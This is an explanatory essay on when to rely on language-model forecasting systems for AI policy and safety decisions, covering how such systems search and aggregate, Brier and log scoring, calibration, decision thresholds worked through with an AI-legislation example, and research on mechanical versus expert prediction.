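# When to rely on language-model forecasters for strategic decisions about AI

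## What a language-model forecaster is and how its forecasts are scored

A language-model forecaster is an automated system that gathers evidence about a specified future event and estimates the probability that it will happen. It uses one or more language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to a search engine and sometimes to databases. Each question must eventually have a yes-or-no answer, so it comes with a deadline and a written rule for what counts as a yes. By 2026 the best of these systems had matched top human forecasters on several public tests, and some people now propose using them to guide AI policy, safety decisions inside AI companies, and grantmaking.

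Economists and weather services have long used computers to forecast by fitting statistical models to long runs of numbers. Language models made it possible to automate judgmental forecasting, in which a person reads the news, recalls similar cases and settles on a figure. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described the first automated system to come near a human crowd at judgmental forecasting. The system's Brier score, an error measure explained below, was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is roughly what most language models of the day scored without search. Newer systems use much stronger models and searches that adapt as they go, but they follow a recognisably similar sequence of steps.

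### One question, start to finish

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how one such system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, worked through a minor question. In January 2025, President Trump had ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America, and the system had to forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1. This was a backtest, so the deadline had already passed, and Murphy restricted the system to information from before the forecast date.

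The system must first turn the question into search queries. Halawi and colleagues found that searching on the question as worded missed a lot of relevant information, so they prompted the model to split the question into sub-questions and search on each. For an election, this adds searches on campaign finances and the economy to the search for polls. Murphy's system splits the question as it goes. After each step, the model writes a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open, which guide its next search.

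On one run the record went like this. The probability started at 0.50, for no information. A first search turned up the point that attempts to rename places usually fail, and the figure dropped to 0.05. Then the model opened a WorldAtlas page and took in the executive order and the fact that Google Maps had already changed its label; up to 0.65. Several more searches settled nothing. At the tenth and last step the model submitted 0.28, on the grounds that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update. No fresh evidence came in at that last step. The model had put together two things already in its notes. (Despite the system's name, nothing here applies Bayes' rule. The model just writes down a new number, and a version that did compute the update from the model's ratings of the evidence scored worse.)

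Search results pass through two filters before the model reasons about them. The first is for relevance. Halawi and colleagues had a cheaper model rate each article from its title and first 250 words, discarded those with low ratings, and summarised the rest. The second is for date and matters only in backtests, where a page from after the forecast date may reveal the answer. Murphy's system limits the search engine by date, has a second model check the results for later information, cuts off data series at the forecast date, and blocks web pages likely to contain the outcome. A page's date stamp is not enough by itself, because publishers update old pages. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) searched for news of a company's shares as of July 2024, and the search tool returned the price from July 2025.

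Murphy then ran the procedure five times from scratch. The runs made different searches and reached different conclusions, with an average forecast of 0.57. WorldAtlas did not make the change, so the average wrongly favoured a change, and the only run to give a probability below 0.5, at 0.28, was by far the most accurate. The spread also shows that a system like this can produce different outputs from the same inputs, unlike mechanical prediction.

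Averaging is still the right habit, since nobody knows beforehand which run will be the good one. It is less clear whether anything beats a plain average. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, make ten forecasts per question and give them to a supervisor, which is another language model. When the supervisor only read the ten forecasts and wrote its own figure, it did worse than the plain average (0.1168 against 0.1140), apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. When it listed the disagreements, ran new searches to settle them, and replaced the average only if it rated its own correction as high-confidence, the score improved to 0.1125. Murphy tried a supervisor modelled on theirs and found it worse than the average. The gains are small and depend on details of the method, so a buyer should not pay much for a clever way of combining forecasts.

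The last step is statistical recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, pulling their answers toward 50%. In one of their examples the model worked out that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving the week, then shaved its answer to 97% to cover unknowns. Their remedy is Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks a forecast $p$ on the log-odds scale:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

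With $a$ above 1 and $b$ at zero, every forecast moves away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set $a$ to √3, following earlier theoretical work on pooling opinions. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. Their complete system, including this step, scored 0.1076 on 498 questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a public test whose questions come partly from prediction markets (sites where people bet on events) and partly from data series such as share prices. Recalibration improved their score more than increasing the number of runs from one to ten.

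The correction has not worked as well elsewhere, though. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same formula, also with √3, to a different set of forecasts, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correction probably suits a model that hedges too much and overshoots on one that hedges less. It also can only push a forecast further in the direction it already leans, so it would have moved the WorldAtlas average, which was on the wrong side at 57%, to 62%.

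Forecasting this way is quick and cheap. Murphy reports that each question takes one to eight minutes, and that running 400 questions five times each cost about $250, or about 60 cents per question for all five runs. Both systems answer only whether X will happen by date Y, not questions of the form "if we do A, will X happen?", which people making decisions tend to ask.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

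The squaring is there to make honesty pay. If an event's real chance is $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$, the expected score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports the real chance. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and rounding up to 100% worsens the average score to 0.30. The second term reflects randomness in the outcome, which no forecasting skill can remove, so a score of 0.15 means little unless we know which questions it came from.

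On the WorldAtlas question, the sceptical run scored 0.08. The average forecast scored 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored but better than the five runs' average score of about 0.36. Because the penalty is the square of the error, an average forecast can never score worse than the average of the separate scores.

Some leaderboards now convert the Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which higher is better. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The Brier score of Alur and colleagues' complete system converts to about 67.

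The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which matters for anyone worried about disasters. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, though the second forecaster gave the event a tenth of the probability. Logarithmic scores separate the two more clearly. The forecasting site Metaculus uses one, called the baseline score, which gives 100 for a certain and correct forecast and 0 for a forecast of 50%. It would give these two forecasts about −564 and −897. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Murphy's system can't submit different forecasts for two such risks, because its submission tool rounds anything below 2% up to 2%.

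### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about a fifth of the events it gives a 20% chance occur. Calibration matters because a decision rule such as "act above 10%" makes no sense if the events a forecaster puts at 10% happen 30% of the time.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. The WorldAtlas question belonged to a set of 113 from a Metaculus tournament, of which 25 (22%) resolved yes. A forecaster who knew only that base rate and answered 22% to every question, whether about a coup or about Uber opening in the Turks and Caicos Islands, would be perfectly calibrated. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.17, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the forecasts would be useless for choosing among cases, because they would all be the same.

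A well-calibrated forecaster can still lack the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Researchers call this ability resolution or discrimination, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report it separately from calibration for this reason in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. A Brier score should therefore be compared with the score from forecasting the base rate on the same questions. A forecast of 50% on every question scores 0.25, which is too easy to beat when most questions resolve the same way.

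### Scores relative to other forecasters

Murphy ran 12 versions of a forecasting system on the same 400 questions. Differences between the questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between the systems explained under 3%. Some questions are easy, such as whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month. On others, such as whether a share price will rise, every forecaster scores close to chance. A forecaster who answers easy questions can therefore score better than a more skilled one who answers hard questions, so raw scores from different tests can't be compared directly.

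The cleanest way to compare forecasters is to score them only on questions they all answered. Where that isn't possible, a benchmark can adjust for difficulty. *ForecastBench* does this for market questions by subtracting the score that the market price would have earned. If the market gave 30% to something that then happened, a forecaster who said 50% gets credit for doing better than the market. Metaculus's peer score works similarly. It takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and compares it with the average logarithm for everyone else. If a forecaster said 80% when the others were around 60%, they earn about 29 points if the event happens. A forecaster who agreed with the others earns no points, even if they were all accurate.

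A relative score is hard to interpret without knowing which forecasters it was measured against and whether the system saw their answers. Many systems get the current market price in their prompt. Alur and colleagues point out that the best overall system in the original *ForecastBench* results had the price and scored 0.109 on the market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. Their own system beat the price, scoring 0.075, but they warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability, especially when someone extrapolates to subjects with no market.

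### Superforecasters

Headlines compare language-model forecasters with superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project won, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its methods.

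At the end of the first year the project put its top 2%, 60 people out of more than two thousand, in five teams of twelve. In the second year these superforecasters did not slip back toward the average, as they should have if their success had been luck. Mellers and colleagues found that on forecasts made in the first week of a question, the superforecasters scored 0.25, while the other groups ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. (These figures use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2; halving them makes them comparable with the others here.) Some of that lead came from working alongside other strong forecasters, and perhaps some from the flattering label. Tetlock and colleagues say they had not yet separated these effects from talent.

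*ForecastBench* recruited 39 superforecasters, let them read and comment on one another's forecasts, and took the median answer to each question. Alur and colleagues found that an average of eight people answered each question, and sometimes only three. A model that is "level with superforecasters" on this benchmark therefore matches a small, well-informed group. That is a higher standard than matching one skilled forecaster, but still well below what human experts could achieve with time and money.

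### Three levels of reliance

Even when a forecaster scores well, someone has to decide how much authority its forecasts should have. Suppose an AI company about to release a model asks a forecaster for the chance that outsiders will get past the model's safeguards within 90 days. The company could treat the forecast as advice, putting it in the release memo next to the testers' report and letting the executive in charge decide how much weight to give it. It could make the forecast a default, so that a probability above, say, 10% delays the release unless the executive overrides the delay and records a reason. Or it could make the forecast binding, so that a probability above the threshold delays the release automatically and no one in the company can waive the delay.

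The levels differ in what happens when the person and the forecaster disagree. If the forecast is advice, the person can overrule it without explanation. If it is a default, the person has to justify departing from it, and a busy person will often let it stand. Under a binding rule, the forecast is followed despite the disagreement. Advice can also become a default without anyone checking whether the forecaster is accurate enough to justify the change. This has happened in practice if no executive has departed from the forecast in two years.

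Builders of these forecasters still call for human oversight. Murphy recommends it for sensitive uses, and Alur and colleagues write that their work does not "obviate the need for human oversight in high-stakes decision tasks". Taken at face value, these statements rule out treating forecasts as binding when the stakes are high. They leave open whether to use forecasts as advice or as the default, and most of the disagreement is about that choice.

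## Stating the decision and what a forecast could change in it

Before deciding whether to treat forecasts as advice, a default or a binding rule, a decision-maker needs to know whether any forecast could change what they do. Whether policymakers should use language-model forecasters depends on at least their accuracy, impartiality, cost and relevance to policy. Advocates tend to argue from accuracy alone, but a forecaster can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

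### What advocates claim

Claims that language models forecast accurately predate the systems that now match top forecasters. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that it was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 87.0% for the site's human crowd. They called the bot superhuman because crowds usually beat individuals. Accuracy here normally means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. This is a weak test because someone who always answers "no" does well when most questions resolve no. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, but only on "traditional forecasting questions", which ask whether an event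 will happen by a given date.

Phan and colleagues also hoped that a forecasting AI would be a "neutral intelligent third party" that gives policymakers impartial probabilities. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) suggest that trusted systems with strong records could align the expectations of opposing parties. Alexander suggests in the July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people may be slower to accuse a machine of bias than to accuse a human forecaster. But a machine could escape suspicion and still be biased, which would be the worst case. Alexander concedes that a company could build in a bias, a government could impose one, or one could come from the training text. Forecasts about AI policy carry an obvious conflict of interest, since the underlying model often comes from a company that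 the policy would regulate. One test is to put the same policy questions to forecasters built on different companies' models and see whether the errors favor each maker's interests.

Speed and low cost are the easiest claims to verify. Alexander asked a forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 in credits, and gave a 7% probability with 212 sources. A competitor, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know which forecast was right until 2040. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Murphy's system costs about 60 cents for five runs.

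The fourth claim is that the forecasts bear on policy choices. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that good forecasts of new technologies and their strategic implications could help people prepare for the challenges ahead. Their argument is strongest if few people with power over AI want a catastrophe, because then much of the danger comes from misjudgement, which a forecast might correct. Alexander adds that politicians are hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously but people who work on AI safety are not, so a forecaster that could handle questions about AI might quickly find a place in "AI policy and grantmaking decisions". He considers forecasters still unproven on conditional questions, causal questions, and questions about AI progress. Those are most of the questions that someone making AI policy would want to ask. So the most important of the four claims has the least support, and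 evidence for the other three can't stand in for it, because a cheap, unbiased and correct forecast may still not change a decision.

### Who uses forecasts, and why many institutions don't

The clearest public case of a forecast affecting a decision about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that runs *ForecastBench*. Participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that AI models would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. That forecast helped prompt Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The institute also reports that it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling their models and advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those decisions would have been different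 without the institute's input. Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, but *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites this as an example of a practice still rare enough to make the news.

Other institutions look ahead without relying on probabilities. Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the UK's Government Office for Science has developed five scenarios for testing policy. A scenario can show that a policy would fail in a plausible future before anyone has agreed how likely that future is. Downing Street did set up a forecasting operation, but later disbanded it.

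This patchy record is partly due to inconvenience. As Alexander describes the process, a client has to find a superforecaster, spend a long time settling what the question means, wait weeks for the answer, and then convince colleagues who have never heard of superforecasters that the answer means something. Language-model forecasters remove most of that inconvenience, but other obstacles remain. Keeping score embarrasses senior people who turn out to be wrong. A good average over hundreds of questions does little to reassure a minister who has one decision to make. The minister also usually wants to know what to do. During an outbreak, an explanation of how the disease spreads is more useful than a forecast of a 40% chance that cases will pass 100,000, because it suggests where to intervene.

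Institutions may also lose something by handing the work to a machine. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares it to having a language model write your essay, because however good the result, you have missed the experience of thinking it through. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to reason about the future in a structured way, and Harford cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. This argument seems right for a ministry that is working out how AI might affect its area, since its officials may need the practice more than the forecast. It matters less to someone who already understands the problem and needs many probabilities quickly.

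Even an enthusiast may ignore an unwelcome forecast. Alexander asked both systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty that slows AI development and uses cryptography to check what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. Alexander decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question, but admitted that dismissing their forecasts was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

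He may well have been right to doubt the number, but believing it wouldn't have settled whether to fund a campaign for a treaty. That depends on what the treaty would be worth and how much the campaign would raise its chances. A campaign that moves the probability from 1% to 2% could justify a great deal of money, while one that leaves it at 30% justifies none. Alexander had asked about an interesting event, but the funding decision required asking how much a campaign would change the event's probability.

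### Turning a decision into questions

It is safer to start by establishing who is deciding, between which options, by when, and what they would have to learn to change their choice. The forecasting question can then be written, with a deadline, a source that will settle it, and a rule for awkward cases.

In this example, the agency and its figures are invented but the bills are real. In January 2027, a US agency must decide whether to hire 20 specialists now, in case Congress passes a bill on frontier AI (the most capable models) by the middle of the year. Recruiting takes months, so if the agency waits for the vote, it will start work late.

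Several quite different bills could produce a yes to the obvious forecasting question, which is whether Congress will pass an AI bill by June 30, 2027. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a measure to put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In September Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A law that only secured the existing centre's legal status and funding might create no work for the agency.

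"Pass" is also the wrong verb, because a bill might get through both houses and never become law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. A better question would be, "By June 30, 2027, will a federal law be in force that requires this agency to evaluate frontier AI models?" The agency might add a second question about whether Congress will provide the money, since it could be given the duty without the budget for 20 salaries.

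This question is narrower than the agency's original worry. That is usually an improvement, but narrowing a larger worry can remove much of what people cared about. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem when it asked about existential catastrophe from AI. It wanted a broad definition that included a permanent dystopia, but couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding when one had arrived. It settled on human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Under this definition, a world in which AI systems hold all the power and keep eight billion people alive would not count as an existential catastrophe. The institute also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Among participants sceptical of AI risk, the median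 estimate for that outcome was 1%, about eight times their median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe, so "the sceptics' estimate" depends heavily on which definition is used.

A forecast can also mislead when the outcome is poorly measured. In explaining its 7% forecast on the common cold, FutureSearch noted that the US does not routinely count colds across the population, so even a real halving might be impossible to demonstrate. Some of the other 93% may therefore reflect missing data rather than a failure to stop colds. A question about dangerous AI behaviour has the same weakness if it resolves on the incidents that companies disclose. A law requiring more disclosure would raise the count even if the companies' models became safer.

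Cheap forecasts help here because the agency can afford to ask the forecaster five versions of its question. If the answers are close together, the wording probably doesn't matter much. If they range from 5% to 40%, the agency hasn't yet decided exactly what it is worried about.

### The decision threshold

Once the question is settled, it's possible to work out how high the probability has to be before acting makes sense. Let $p$ be the chance of a harmful event if nobody acts, $L$ the loss if it happens, $C$ the cost of acting, and $e$ the share of the loss that acting averts. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL$. Acting costs $C$ for certain and leaves the rest of the expected loss, $p(1-e)L$. Acting is better when

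$$C + p(1-e)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is low when acting costs little, the loss is large, or acting is very effective. If $C$ is greater than $eL$, the threshold is above 100% and no forecast could justify acting. The formula also works when the action makes the event less likely instead of less severe; $e$ is then the proportion by which the probability falls. The formula assumes that the decision-maker cares only about expected losses. Someone who would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes should use a larger $L$, which lowers the threshold.

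The other example is a much bigger decision. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlined principles for US legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

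Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose this wait because it fears a catastrophe caused by AI systems that improved too fast for anyone to check them. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and the wait would avert half of that loss. The wait itself would cause a loss of 3 units through delayed benefits and lost ground to competitors. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The threshold is 3/(0.5 × 100), or 6%.

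| Chance of the catastrophe without a wait | Expected loss, no wait | Expected loss, with the wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4 | No wait |
| 6% | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | Wait |
| 20% | 20 | 13 | Wait |
| 40% | 40 | 23 | Wait |

If one forecaster gives 2% and another gives 10%, the government has to work out which to believe, because it should impose the wait at 10% but not at 2%. If the two forecasters give 20% and 40%, they are further apart in percentage points, but the government should impose the wait either way.

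The threshold depends on its inputs, and $e$ is the least certain of them here. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses its model of AI development to project that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both results come from one model, so they don't independently confirm each other. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

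The share of the loss that a delay averts depends on what people do with the extra months. If it takes a year or two to reduce the risk greatly, a four-month delay may avert much less than half of the loss. With $e$ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises from 6% to 30%. The delay is then justified if $p$ is 40% but not if it is 20%, and the difference between 2% and 10% no longer matters because both are below the threshold. A government that worked only on refining $p$ would have missed this, because $e$ concerns what would happen if it acted, which a forecast of the catastrophe doesn't provide.

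The formula defines $p$ as the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts. A sensible forecaster who is asked only whether a catastrophe will happen will allow for the possibility that governments step in. That forecast will be too low to use as $p$ when a government is deciding whether to step in.

### When a better forecast has no value

A forecast is useful for a decision only if it could change what the decision-maker does. Suppose that hiring now would cost the agency $2 million whether or not Congress passes a new law, that being unprepared for the law would cost it $10 million, and that hiring now would avert 80% of that loss. Hiring now then has the lower expected cost if the probability of the law passing is above 2/(0.8 × 10), or 25%.

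The agency initially gives the law a 30% chance, so it would hire, at an expected total cost of $2.6 million. Suppose it can first consult a well-calibrated forecaster that is equally likely to answer 10% or 50%. At 10% the agency wouldn't hire, and its expected loss would be $1 million. At 50% it would hire, at an expected cost of $3 million. The average is $2 million, so the forecast has an expected value of $600,000. All of that value comes from the 10% answer, which saves the agency from hiring people it probably won't need. If the only plausible answers were 40% and 70%, the agency would hire in both cases, and the forecast would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

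In general, choosing the wrong side of the threshold costs

$$eL\,|p - p^*|,$$

where $p^*$ is the threshold. Mistakes close to the threshold are therefore cheap, and there's little point in paying to learn whether a risk is 5% or 7% when the threshold is 6%. The expensive mistakes are large ones that cross it.

The Brier score penalises errors differently. In the waiting-period example, where the threshold is 6%, a forecaster who gives 30% to a risk that is really 45% adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, but the government still makes the right choice. A forecaster who gives 4% to a risk that is really 9% adds only 0.0025, a ninth as much, but the government skips a wait it should have imposed, at an expected loss of 1.5 units. A buyer choosing between forecasters should look at how they perform around the buyer's threshold, because an average over all questions can hide this.

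More options mean more thresholds. Suppose the government could also impose a longer wait that costs 10 units and averts three quarters of the loss. The longer wait beats the shorter one when the risk is above 28%. The difference between a 20% and a 40% risk didn't affect whether to wait, but it now determines how long to wait. It helps to list the realistic options before concluding that a forecast has no value. For the agency, these might include hiring five people, or advertising the jobs and delaying the offers until a committee votes.

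A forecast can also be useless for reasons other than the arithmetic. The agency can't act on one that arrives after the hiring deadline or during a hiring freeze. A forecast also has no value if the decision-maker will dismiss it when it is unwelcome, as with the treaty. One partial remedy is to write down the threshold, and what will happen on each side of it, before seeing the forecast. This makes it harder to reject an unwelcome result by claiming afterwards that the question was unfair.

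A better forecast of a risk may not settle a disagreement between people who already agree that the risk is serious. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. Both already think that the danger justifies slowing down. They disagree about how much a slowdown in one country would achieve and what its downsides would be, so a more accurate probability of catastrophe, on its own, would give neither of them much reason to change position.

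## Where fixed rules have predicted better than experts

When a decision does turn on a probability, someone has to choose where the probability comes from. Psychologists have spent 70 years comparing two sources. Mechanical prediction applies a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same output. A university that adds up each applicant's test scores and grades and admits the top 50 is predicting mechanically. With expert judgment, a person reads the same files and combines the evidence in their head. (Older papers call this clinical prediction, because many of the experts were clinical psychologists.)

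Fixed rules have usually predicted at least as well as experts, and often better. Language-model forecasters are also machines, but whether we should expect them to do as well depends on what made the rules better.

### The comparisons

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert and statistical predictions of outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, according to Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the mechanical method nearly always matched or beat expert judgment.

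*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is now the standard reference on those 136 studies. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of predictions about human health and behaviour, and it found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the rule did better in 63 of the studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. When the two are equally accurate, the rule is still the better choice if it costs less, which it nearly always does. A later meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners found a similar margin, 13% in its most stringent set of comparisons.

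Hiring and admissions show a larger gap. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's for the same kind of applicant, based on much the same evidence. They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to what happened and 1 when they match it perfectly. For job performance, the formulas averaged 0.44 and the experts 0.28. For students' grades, the averages were 0.58 and 0.48. There was almost no gap for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree (0.47 against 0.46), though the experts' figure came from only 161 students. The experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, in which faculty members rated 38 students.

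Rules have done less well in medical diagnosis, where the few studies that compare them with doctors rarely find the rules superior. Much of the difference in results probably comes from rules and doctors using different thresholds for suspecting disease. A lower threshold misses fewer sick patients but sends more healthy ones for tests, so which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

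The comparison closest to policy work is Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, based on forecasts from 284 experts. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, highly educated specialists predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also compared the experts with crude extrapolation rules, such as assuming the recent rate of change would continue, and found no area where the experts clearly beat them. Formal statistical models did better still. Later tournaments that identified superforecasters showed that some people can forecast politics well, but mostly on questions that closed within months.

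These reviews share some of their studies, so together they form one large body of evidence rather than several independent ones. But that evidence covers many kinds of experts and outcomes, and almost all of the findings are in the same direction.

### Why rules win

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study in which 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles, each with 11 scores, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whom other clinicians had diagnosed independently. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments, then used them as a formula in place of the psychologist. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 26 of 29 cases, which is hard to explain unless people are inconsistent.

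The formula came entirely from the psychologist's own answers, not the true diagnoses, so it could not have contained better knowledge of mental illness than the psychologist had. But it always gave the same answer for the same file, while a person who sees a file twice often reaches two different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein regard this noise in human judgment as the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

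Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then asked how much the psychologists' weights had contributed. They kept only the direction of each variable (higher grades predict success, say) and drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each set of data. They also tried equal weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports these correlations with the actual outcome:

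| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

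The last column shows how fitted weights did on cases not used to fit them. They clearly beat equal weights only on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients for 11 variables. The grades data had 90 students for 10 variables, and Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they beat equal ones. This is encouraging for new problems with little history, because equal weights need no past outcomes, only agreement on which variables matter and in which direction.

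A small example with invented numbers shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose a test score correlates 0.4 with later job performance, an interview rating correlates 0.2, and the two are unrelated to each other. The best formula gives the test twice the weight of the interview, and its predictions correlate with performance at

$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.45.$$

Equal weights give a correlation with performance of (0.4 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.42. Even reversing the ideal weights, so that the interview counts double, gives (0.4 + 2 × 0.2)/√5, or 0.36. An expert might have the ideal weights in mind but apply them inconsistently, so that the expert's judgments correlate only 0.7 with what those weights would produce. The ideal weights give a correlation of 0.45, so if the lapses are random, the expert's correlation with performance is 0.7 × 0.45, or 0.31, which is lower than that of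 either formula with the wrong weights.

Equal weighting requires a common scale. Dawes imagines one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Most people don't know how to trade 70 test points against 0.4 grade points. If the averages are 650 and 3.5, with standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread) of 50 and 0.2, the first applicant is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below on grades, which totals +1. The second is 0.6 above on the test and one above on grades, which totals +1.6, and so ranks higher.

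Details left out of a rule also can't affect its predictions, whereas interviewers hear many vivid details and can easily mistake them for informative ones. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

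Experts are still needed to choose the variables. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, which can then simply be added together.

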